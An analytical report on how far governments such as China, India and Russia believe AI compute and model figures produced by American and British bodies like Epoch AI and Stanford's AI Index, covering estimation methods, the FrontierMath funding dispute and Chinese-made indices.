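# Whether Rival Governments Believe Each Other's AI Data

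## What makes one country's AI figures believable to another

Most public figures on how much artificial intelligence each country has are estimates. Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, the leading American developers no longer publish the size of their models, and no international inspectorate counts the chips or measures the models. Five organisations supply much of the missing information. Three are private American bodies (Epoch AI, Stanford University's AI Index and METR), and two are government bodies (CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain). Together they publish figures on the computing power in each country, what the leading models can do, and how far Chinese models trail American ones.

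The people who produce these figures work and raise their money in the United States or a close ally, and they often depend on American companies for access. This does not make the figures wrong, but a ministry in Beijing, Moscow or New Delhi has to ask what the same people would have published if the facts had been different, which a ministry in London mostly does not.

### Who produces the figures

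Many of the public figures on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, come from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Its databases cover more than 3,200 AI models, over 500 large computing clusters, the sales of the main chip makers, and data centres that it tracks through satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organisation as "nonadvocacy" and its perspective as neutral. Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies.

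Epoch AI gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is more than 90% of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch has also worked with or for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, a British government department and the European Union's AI Office, and it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. No Chinese company or agency appears among its listed partners.

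The AI Index is a yearly statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It covers many more subjects than Epoch does, including investment, patents, jobs, laws and public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a steering committee that includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google alongside academics, mostly from American universities. An outside guide, *AI Index*, names Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the funders of the 2026 edition. The Index takes much of its data from other organizations, and its data on AI models comes from Epoch. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) uses Epoch's database for its counts of notable models by country, which were 50 American and 30 Chinese for 2025. Epoch is therefore the upstream source, meaning the original dataset from which later reports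 take a figure, so an official who finds the same number in both places still has only one source for it.

METR, another American nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer without help. Its best-known figure is the time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. It also assesses companies from the inside, and recently published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, a stricter rule than Epoch's. However, AI companies give it large amounts of free model access, and it has run assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its income comes from foundations and individuals, and Britain's AI Security Institute also donates.

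That institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66 million a year, according to AISI's *About*. It tests leading models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its stated audience is policymakers in Britain "and allied governments", which excludes most of the governments whose belief this report examines.

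The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024, MeriTalk reported, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and some tests can take place in classified settings, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. CAISI has also tested Chinese models and rated them behind American ones.

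CAISI has since moved closer to politics. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A foreign government that already saw CAISI as an arm of American policy is unlikely to change its mind now.

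These five are also not fully independent of one another. AISI helps fund METR, and Epoch has built a benchmark for METR, written a joint report with the AI Index, and advised the department that houses AISI. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected sources would be.

### The FrontierMath affair

The clearest test of Epoch's independence so far involved FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) that Epoch announced in November 2024. Its hard mathematics problems are unpublished so that the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them, Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI's o3 model scored a little over 25% when it was unveiled that December. Around the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

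Epoch AI did not at first reveal the terms on which OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, and Epoch then published the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it publicly, but did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

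OpenAI's access to the questions and answers made its FrontierMath results harder to compare with those of competitors, including Chinese companies, that took the test without that access. None of this shows that o3's score was false. Epoch AI later wrote that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", and promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give companies equal access. It has kept working with OpenAI on FrontierMath and now includes the contracts on its public list.

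### How an estimate of compute comes about

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. Stocks of chips are therefore usually expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI calculates a chip's value by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's number. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, can perform 512 trillion per second, against roughly 1,980 trillion for the H100, so each one counts as 0.26 H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. But the unit is based only on specified peak speed, and the work a cluster actually does also depends on memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software.

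Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates chip sales by Nvidia, the largest seller, from audited revenue. It takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware, splits it between chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by an estimated price per chip. As a rough example, Nvidia's compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. If 80% of that came from the H100 and its sister chip, the H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. At $25,000 each, it sold about 3.3 million, and at $32,000, about 2.6 million.

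The Nvidia figures are fairly solid because they can be compared with totals the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given in public. In late 2025 he said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, excluding China. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch already had Huang's numbers, and raised its price ranges for the H100's generation in 2024 and 2025 partly because of them, so the comparison is not a blind test. Even so, Epoch's second total is about 15% below his, a gap that Epoch only partly explains and that gives some idea of how wrong the method can be.

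Huawei, the main Chinese maker, offers no such check, so Epoch has to combine the guesses of outside analysts. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000, perhaps because it counted just the chips made entirely within China. Epoch relied mostly on SemiAnalysis, whose work it found more detailed, and estimated 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks narrow when the chip counts differ by a factor of four. If the Commerce Department's number covered all of Huawei's chips, the true total would be far below the interval's lower bound. The interval reflects Epoch's uncertainty after it chose which sources to trust, and a sceptical government may well dispute that choice.

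Chinese figures are not always less reliable than American ones. Cambricon, a Chinese company, trades on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes an annual report, from which Epoch AI worked out sales of about 110,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 after subtracting a few thousand small chips. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for an American company, Amazon, which says little about its own Trainium chips, so Epoch AI relies on known clusters. It estimated that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, with a range from 500,000 to a million, based on Amazon's statement that it had nearly 500,000 running by October.

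The compute used to train a single model is often harder to estimate for American models than for Chinese ones. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word), so an analyst can estimate the compute from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and see its size, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the size of their models, so Epoch has to estimate compute from the developer's hardware or, failing that, from the model's benchmark scores. For this reason, Stanford HAI warns that its comparison of American and Chinese training compute in recent years "cannot be fully substantiated."

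Estimating a country's total AI compute also requires tracking chips across borders, which Epoch AI does with customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. American export controls have barred the sale of many advanced chips to China, but Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Part of the evidence comes from China's own statistics. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

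A chip can also be in one country and its user in another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own. A Chinese firm that rents servers in Malaysia will appear to have less compute in a count by location than in a count by user. Two governments can therefore disagree about a "national" figure even when both have calculated it correctly.

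### Accurate is one thing, fair another

David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, asked why some scientific advice on environment and development changed what people did while other advice, at least as sound scientifically, went unread. They argued that an audience must find the information relevant to its decisions (salience), and that it also judges how accurate a claim is (credibility) and how fairly it was produced, including whether the process respected the audience's own interests and views (legitimacy).

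An analyst can accept AI data as technically sound and still doubt its legitimacy. Epoch publishes the code behind its Nvidia estimates, so an analyst in Beijing can rerun it and get the same result. The analyst may also find the smuggling estimate competent, but still object that an American group chose to measure smuggling, that its work helps American officials close gaps in their export controls, and that nobody Chinese had a say in the method. Better statistics will not answer these objections, because they concern the estimate's legitimacy rather than its accuracy. The problem is acute for CAISI. NIST lists giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements, and China, as the other competitor, can hardly feel represented in that work.

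Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to raise one quality can lower another. Including every party in an assessment makes it seem fairer to them, but may make specialists suspect that politics shaped the findings. Excluding the parties has the reverse effect. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members come from many countries, therefore risks looking political to specialists, while Epoch risks looking unfair to the governments involved.

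### What an interested party's word is worth

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) explains why reports are less informative when the sender has an interest in how they are used. In its model, a sender knows a fact and a receiver must act on the sender's word. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Suppose the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the sender always wants the receiver to settle on a number 0.1 above the truth. Exact reports cannot last, because if the receiver takes them at face value, the sender will overstate the number by 0.1. If the receiver then subtracts 0.1 to compensate, the sender will soon overstate it by 0.2.

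Vaguer messages can still be believable. Suppose the sender can say only "low", for anything under 0.3, or "high", for anything above. A receiver who hears "low" settles on 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" settles on 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to settle on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so neither message is better for the sender. Under 0.3 the sender does better with "low", and over 0.3 with "high", so the sender has no reason to lie and the receiver can believe both messages. These messages are less precise than an exact figure, and they get coarser as the gap between the two sides' interests widens. Once the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be off by 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

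Crawford and Sobel's model only partly applies to AI figures. In their model, the receiver knows how biased the sender is, but a government has to guess, and one that overestimates Epoch's loyalty to Washington will reject good data. More importantly, their receiver cannot check the sender's claims, whereas anyone with Nvidia's accounts can check a count based on them, and anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model. Crawford and Sobel's model fits best when the evidence is secret, as with a classified test of an unreleased system.

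How much a report should change an official's mind depends on how often the source would make it if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. Suppose an official sees a 50% chance that a rival country has more compute than some threshold, and then a neutral source reports that it does. A neutral source is one whose findings are not expected to depend on which side they help. Suppose this one reports the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. In 200 such cases, half of them true, the official would hear 90 correct reports and 20 mistaken ones. The claim is true in 90 of those 110 cases, so the official should now give it an 82% chance.

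| Source | Reports the claim if true | Reports the claim if false | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Eager to say it | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Reluctant to say it | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

The eager source announces the truth more often than either of the others, but its announcement is nearly worthless as evidence because it would probably have said the same thing even if it were false. The official would learn much more from its silence. The reluctant source misses 40% of true cases, but its reports change the official's estimate the most. Such a report is a statement against interest, a claim that is more readily believed because it hurts the side making it. Epoch's admission about FrontierMath was one. A sceptical official who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true would raise that to 33% after hearing the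 neutral source, 12% after the eager one and 57% after the reluctant one.

The percentages in the middle columns reflect the reader's opinion of the source, which varies between readers. An official in London may see Epoch as the neutral source, while one in Beijing may see it as the eager one. After reading the same report, the first would be at 82% and the second at 54%, without either making a reasoning error. More reports of the same kind will not quickly bring their estimates closer, especially if the reports all draw on the same upstream source.

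It can also be hard to tell which result a source would prefer. Stanford HAI concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, both Chinese, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than in most of 2025. These findings sound like admissions because they come from an American university and a British ministry, but a close race also supports the case for bigger safety budgets in London and lighter regulation in Washington, so a suspicious reader could conclude that both sources wanted to find one.

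### Citing, conceding, relying

How much a government's use of a rival's figure reveals about whether it believes the figure depends on what it does with it. The least it can do is cite the figure in a speech or a white paper. This is weak evidence of belief, because officials cite numbers that suit them. A minister who wants to show that the country is catching up will quote a foreign report that supports this, whether or not the ministry trusts the report's methods.

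When a government publicly accepts a figure that embarrasses it or strengthens the other side's case, the most likely reason is that it believes the figure or sees no hope of disputing it. Silence or denial is weaker evidence of disbelief, because governments often believe in private what they deny in public. A planning ministry, for example, may work from Epoch's spreadsheets for years without saying so.

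The most demanding use of a figure is in an agreement, where it decides whether a country has broken a promise. Suppose two countries agreed to cap their AI compute at a fixed number of H100-equivalents. Each would need a source it expected to be right even when the result went against its interests. Each would also want some say in how the source counted and a way to contest the result, so the source would have to be legitimate as well as credible. The figures would also have to be far more precise than those quoted in a speech. An estimate of smuggled chips that runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million is good enough to quote, but under a cap, a country could hide more than a million H100-equivalents inside that range and nobody could prove a breach.

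## How China, Russia and India use American AI data

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute under China's industry ministry. In January 2026 it published *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)*, a survey of the AI industry that covers everything from chips to robots and farm machinery. CAICT credits Epoch AI as a source for at least four of the survey's charts, without comment and in the same small print it uses to credit itself.

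### Epoch AI's data in a Chinese state survey

CAICT made two of the charts by arranging data from Epoch, without adding any of its own. One shows the amount of training data behind AI models from 1950 to 2025. The other shows "data density", the amount of training data divided by the number of parameters. CAICT illustrated density with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-32B was trained on about 18 trillion tokens and has 32.5 billion parameters, or about 554 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens but has about a trillion parameters, so its density is only about 36. CAICT concluded that the industry no longer improves its models simply by raising density.

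Figures can change when one organisation cites another. CAICT, citing Epoch, put the training data of recent general-purpose models at close to 10¹⁵ but gave no unit. If the unit is tokens, that is about 28 times the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-Max. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same Epoch database, describes leading models as training on tens of trillions of tokens. CAICT may have used another unit or made a mistake, but in either case an official who read the figure in its survey might blame Epoch.

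A third chart shows the electrical power of the world's largest computing clusters and lists CAICT and Epoch as sources. CAICT projects that this power could grow by a factor of about 4.2 a year over the next three years, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 5.3, compared with doubling each year since 2019. It presents the projection as its own calculation and does not separate Epoch's contribution from its own.

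The projection is bold. Growth of 4.2 times a year comes to about 74 times over three years, with an interval of about 30 to 149 times. CAICT describes Colossus 2, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the first to reach one gigawatt. A leading cluster that started from there would draw 74 gigawatts three years later. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so even the low end of CAICT's interval would give one cluster as much power as all of them have now. A smaller starting point would make the result less extreme. The chart credits Epoch, but that does not mean Epoch would defend the forecast.

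The fourth chart shows how well 11 Chinese cloud platforms ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 during 2025. CAICT credits both Epoch and itself for the chart, but it attributes the data to its own monitoring in the text and does not explain what Epoch contributed. According to that monitoring, the share of successful requests rose from 87% in February to more than 99% in September, and the wait for the first token fell from about three seconds to one.

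CAICT also produces much of its own data. It runs a benchmark called Fangsheng on leading models, including American ones, and checks the quality of datasets at state-owned companies. It tests how accurately Chinese chips run DeepSeek-R1, and found that some roughly matched the results DeepSeek reported on Nvidia hardware. It estimates that China's core AI industry was worth more than 900 billion yuan in 2024. Most of this work depends on access that an American nonprofit would struggle to get. But CAICT relied on Epoch for decades of data on models from around the world. It also took an investment forecast from the American bank Morgan Stanley and a count of Google's daily token use from a Google employee's blog.

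So CAICT, at least, treats Epoch as a normal technical source. This is better evidence of belief than a quotation in a speech, because a chart of training data since 1950 does little to help China argue against anyone. CAICT probably printed it because it thought the data good or knew of nothing better. But CAICT is a research institute, so its view may not be that of the government it serves, and no Chinese obligation depends on any of these charts.

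### How China read Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI published its 2026 AI Index on 13 April 2026, and Chinese outlets covered it within days. Stanford HAI found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed, but that the United States had large leads in investment, data centres and the number of notable models. Chinese editors could therefore choose which of these findings to emphasise.

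China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, mostly chose figures that flattered China. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) describes the Index as marking the end of a long-assumed American lead. It gives China's share of AI patents granted in 2024 (about 74%, against 12% for the United States) and of AI research papers (17.8% against 7.6%). It also quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the American lead might be as short as three to six months. In the article, his remark serves as an American official's admission, against his own country's interest, that the race was close.

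Cheng's article includes some figures that favour the United States. It gives the count of notable models, 50 American to 30 Chinese, and the gap in private AI investment. American investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese figure, and Cheng credited China with catching up despite this gap. The article omits Stanford HAI's findings that the United States had 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and that it still had the higher-impact patents. The patent omission matters more, because Cheng wrote of China's growing dominance in "high-impact papers and intellectual property". Even among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, the United States had 46 and China 41, by the article's own figures.

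The business-news group Caixin also led with the gap, but its *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes the same document less triumphantly. It opens by describing a race with shrinking technological returns and highly concentrated resources.

The most complete Chinese account of the Index came from the Center for Global AI Innovation Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai. CGAIG's long commentary, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), came out three days after the Index and includes both findings that China Daily left out.

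| Finding in the 2026 AI Index | Cheng, China Daily | CGAIG, Fudan |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap nearly closed | Yes, as the main point | Yes |
| 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models | Yes | Yes |
| US private investment 23 times China's | Yes, as a handicap overcome | Yes, with Chinese state funds added |
| US has over ten times as many data centres as any other country | No | Yes |
| US has higher-impact patents | No | Yes |
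| AI companies disclose less than before | No | Yes, as a "measurement crisis" |

CGAIG objected more to the Index's choice of measure than to its numbers. It argued that private investment captures only market activity, while China also finances AI through government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries. According to figures CGAIG took from a footnote in the Index, these funds deployed about $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, of which an estimated $184 billion went to AI. The objection is fair, but including the funds does not close the gap, because American private investors put more into AI in 2025 alone than the funds did over as many as 24 years.

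CGAIG was less careful with a measure that favoured China. It gave China a significant lead in the infrastructure for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to control the AI it uses. This probably rests on a count of supercomputers with state involvement. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows 85 such systems in China and 41 in North America. The count leaves out purely private clusters, and companies own the largest American clusters. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, public and private, and China has 15%, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

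CGAIG's most interesting use of the Index concerned how much AI developers disclose, a subject that China Daily ignored. The average score on a yearly scorecard of disclosure fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and CGAIG concluded that outsiders were losing the ability to check the most advanced systems. Western rules such as the European Union's AI Act assume that somebody can measure and compare those systems, and CGAIG thought that assumption was collapsing. It proposed that regulators demand direct access to models and that agencies audit them jointly. It also called reliable testing one of the few subjects on which China, the United States and Europe could reach real agreement.

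Fudan's scholars used American data to criticise American companies, and then to argue for a measurement system in which China would take part. They listed the steering committee's members from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the Index's credentials and did not object to them. But the same centre did comment on the donors when it reviewed the UN panel's report that July. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, had paid for the panel, and CGAIG's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) said that shared ownership would have to come with such money. CGAIG may expect more of a body that represents every country than of a single university.

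### Fifty models or fifty-nine

The UN panel gives another count of notable models for 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. It cites the 2026 AI Index as its source, but the Index lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China.

Both counts almost certainly come from Epoch AI, whose staff decide by hand which models are notable. A model may qualify because it advanced the state of the art, because it has historical importance or because other researchers cite it often. The count therefore includes only the models they select. Stanford HAI copied Epoch's database on 12 February 2026 and warns in a footnote that totals can differ between editions because Epoch keeps adding both new and older models.

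The most likely source of the panel's numbers is a later copy of the database, but this is a guess. The panel's three figures add up to 107, while the Index elsewhere classifies only 95 models for that year. Stanford HAI counts a model twice if its authors work in two countries, but it also did this when it arrived at 50 and 30, so double-counting alone does not explain the rise.

The figures for 2024 show how large such revisions can be. CGAIG gives counts of 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, and 50 and 30 for 2025, so Chinese output appears to have doubled. But Stanford HAI wrote in the 2026 edition that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. Both can be true only if the 2024 counts have since risen above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China, more than double China's original total. If so, anyone who compares figures from different editions will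 see growth where the current data show a decline.

The difference between 50 and 59 hardly matters to a newspaper, because the ratio of American to Chinese models is 1.67 in the Index and 1.69 in the panel's version, or about five to three in both. But it would matter if two governments had promised to report every notable model, or to stay below some number of them. They would have to agree on the date of the count, the test of what is notable and who applies it, all of which Epoch currently decides.

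The panel's credit also obscures where its model counts came from. A reader in Beijing or Brasília who sees 59 American and 35 Chinese models in a UN document will probably take those for UN figures, or for Stanford's if they check the note. CGAIG praised the panel's work as a factual baseline for all countries and repeated its American figures, 59 models and three-quarters of the computing power in the top clusters. It left out China's 35 models and 15% share of computing power, possibly for lack of space. The omission makes concentration look like an American matter, although by the panel's numbers the United States and China together hold 90% of the computing power in those clusters.

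### When Chinese officials concede the gap

Chinese officials have publicly conceded an American lead in compute. On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the science ministry's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) released its *Global AI Innovation Index*, which it compiles with Peking University from 41 indicators for 46 countries. The index gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to Liu Yin's report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026). The United States has come first in all seven editions.

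Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at ISTIC, said that China was still weak in basic innovation and high-performance computing. It had fewer highly cited papers at the top AI conferences and less AI compute than the United States, and the gap in venture capital was growing. ISTIC also said the United States was far ahead in the size and growth rate of its AI clusters. ISTIC made these remarks at China's main AI showcase and a state newspaper printed them, which suggests they were not just modesty.

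Li's admission is a statement against interest, so Chinese officials very likely believe the compute gap is real. It is weaker evidence that they believe Epoch's or Stanford's estimate of the gap's size, because ISTIC has its own index and Li did not say that an American source had persuaded him. ISTIC, which is under the science ministry, may also have reason to mention the gap, since a shortage of compute is an argument for spending more on it. Alongside the admission, ISTIC reported that the American lead had narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025.

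ISTIC may depend on outside estimates for one of its own prominent figures. Huang Qi, the institute's Communist Party secretary, said that leading Chinese models used compute 30.4% more efficiently on average than leading American ones. ISTIC calculates efficiency by dividing a model's score on an intelligence index by the compute used to train it. For the leading American models, that compute is only an estimate, and an overestimate would overstate the Chinese models' advantage. Liu does not name the source of the estimates.

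CAICT made smaller concessions of the same kind. It wrote that three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters each, from Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group, had not produced a leap in ability like that of OpenAI's o1. It also said Chinese developers were working with limited resources. 姚, 江 and colleagues at Fudan (2026) wrote in *全球人工智能治理趋势* (a report on trends in AI governance) that the United States had the advantage in advanced chip design and cloud platforms but a weak electricity grid. They repeated as fact Stanford's finding that the performance gap had closed.

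These writers objected to what the Americans had chosen to count, or did not mention a figure at all, but none rejected one outright. Beijing has been much more critical of the US government's tests of Chinese models, which come from an agency with a declared interest in the result.

### Indices made in China

ISTIC's index is one of several that Chinese institutions now produce. At the same conference, CGAIG launched the *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (Global AI Governance Index), which scores 40 economies on 37 indicators. The United States comes first with 77.5 points, followed by China with 71.4 and France with 57.6. India scores 48.0.

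The index has four equally weighted parts: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. CGAIG splits each part into two or three groups of indicators, with equal weight for the groups within a part and for the indicators within a group. On most indicators the lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the others are scored in proportion to where they fall between the two.

For very uneven quantities, such as computing power, CGAIG takes logarithms before scoring, a normal way to keep one very large value from pushing all the other scores close to zero. This can greatly change the scores. If the leading country has 75% of the world's compute, the next has 15% and the lowest has 0.075%, the second country would score about 20 out of 100 on a plain scale but about 77 on a logarithmic one. Logarithms measure how many times larger one amount is than another, and 15% is 200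 times the lowest share while 75% is 1,000 times. The logarithmic scale therefore makes a five-to-one gap look modest without falsifying any data.

The choice of the four parts affects the result as much as the arithmetic does. The United States scores 95.9 for capability but 60.4 for inclusiveness, where China leads the world with 75.1. Inclusiveness covers, among other things, the supply of open-weight models, the number of languages models handle, and finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. If only the other three parts were averaged, the American lead would be about 13 points instead of 6.

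CGAIG argues that existing indices give most weight to technical and economic strength, which partly reflects the outlook of the rich countries that have it. Most of the world's people live elsewhere and care more about whether they can get and afford AI. This is a reasonable objection to the legitimacy of Western indices. But CGAIG also says that its four parts match ideas China promotes, and it ends by recommending China's approach to others. American readers therefore have as much reason to be wary of this index as Chinese readers have to be wary of Epoch.

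CGAIG takes four of its 37 indicators from Epoch AI: the computing power of chip clusters, the number of notable models, the supply of open-weight models and the openness of their licences. Four more come from Stanford, three of them from the 2025 AI Index. Together, these eight indicators carry about a fifth of the weight in every country's score. CGAIG lists Epoch among its "authoritative" public sources, alongside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

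Some of this American data is favourable to China. CGAIG ranks China first in the world on 12 indicators, including open-weight models, based on Epoch's database, and governance tools, based on the AI Index. A Chinese accusation that Epoch serves Washington would be harder to defend because Epoch's records support a claim that China likes to make.

The *AGILE Index* is a Chinese index with a narrower purpose. A team led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, produces it, and the 2025 edition covers 40 countries. It assesses how developed each country's AI is, the conditions in which the country governs AI, the tools it has to govern it, and how well those tools work. The team uses policy documents and research output, and tracks AI incidents. CGAIG likens the result to a diagnosis of how mature a country's governance is.

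These indices give Chinese officials their own figures to quote and let Chinese institutions decide what matters, but China still depends on American measurement. ISTIC and CGAIG both put the United States first, by about 18 and 6 points respectively. The leads differ partly because the two institutions chose to count different things.

### Useful figures and trusted sources

When a ministry quotes a flattering figure from a foreign source, that is only weak evidence that it trusts the source. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the ministry trusts the source. The ministry might quote the figure 90% of the time if it trusts the source and 80% of the time if it doesn't, because the figure is useful either way. After seeing the quotation, the observer should raise the chance of trust to only about 53%.

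When a ministry repeats an unwelcome figure, that is stronger evidence that it trusts the source. If a trusting ministry would repeat such a figure 30% of the time and a distrusting one 5%, hearing the ministry repeat it raises the probability of trust from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between welcome and unwelcome figures is real. China Daily's article is therefore almost no evidence of whether Beijing trusts Stanford. ISTIC's admission is better evidence of what officials believe, but not of which sources they trust.

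Trusting a number is also different from thinking its source is neutral. CGAIG comes closest to stating a position. It calls Epoch's data authoritative and uses it in a ranking, but considers the Western choice of what to measure one-sided. In David Cash and colleagues' terms, it treats American data as credible but not fully legitimate. A scholar can build an index on that basis by taking the numbers and changing the weights, but two governments that wanted to limit compute would have to agree on the weights as well.

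### India against the IMF

India is the clearest case of a government choosing the ranking that suits it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, rejected an International Monetary Fund assessment that placed India in a second group of AI powers. He argued that India belonged in the first group and cited Stanford, which ranked India third in the world.

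The IMF should have more legitimacy than Stanford in India, because India is a voting member of the IMF and has no say in what Stanford measures. Vaishnaw still preferred Stanford, a private American university, because its finding was more favorable to India. A government can reject an unwelcome finding even from an institution it partly owns.

Stanford's country ranking comes from its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which CGAIG describes as a comparison of more than 30 countries on over 40 indicators, in areas that include research, the economy, education, infrastructure and public opinion. A broad index like this can rank a large country with many engineers higher than a count of leading models would. Vaishnaw could have found a less favorable picture of India in other Stanford data. In Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025, South Korea comes third with five, and Canada, France, Hong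 Kong and Britain have one each. The chart covers only selected places, and India is not among them.

Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. In ISTIC's index, the third-place country scores about 40, which is 20.5 points behind China and barely half the American score. A country can therefore fairly be described as both "third in the world" and "in the second group". Vaishnaw and the IMF may have disagreed less about India than about where to divide the first group from the second.

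Nobody has yet seen how India responds to an unfavourable Stanford figure. If India fell to tenth in a later edition and ministers kept quoting it, that would be good evidence that they trust the source. Chinese rankings could be another test. CGAIG places India well behind France, Canada and Britain, and an Indian minister would have even less reason to quote a Chinese university on that point.

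### Russia and Malaysia

The evidence on Russia is thin and does not show whether officials and the national AI strategy accept or dismiss foreign rankings. American data could support either response. Stanford HAI's map shows a relatively high number of data centres in Russia, which an official could quote with pride, although the number of buildings reveals little about the computing power inside them. Russia, like India, is missing from Stanford's chart of notable models for 2025, and an official could reply that Epoch's staff in San Francisco overlook Russian work. The UN panel names two Russian model families, GigaChat and YandexGPT, in its account of open-weight development.

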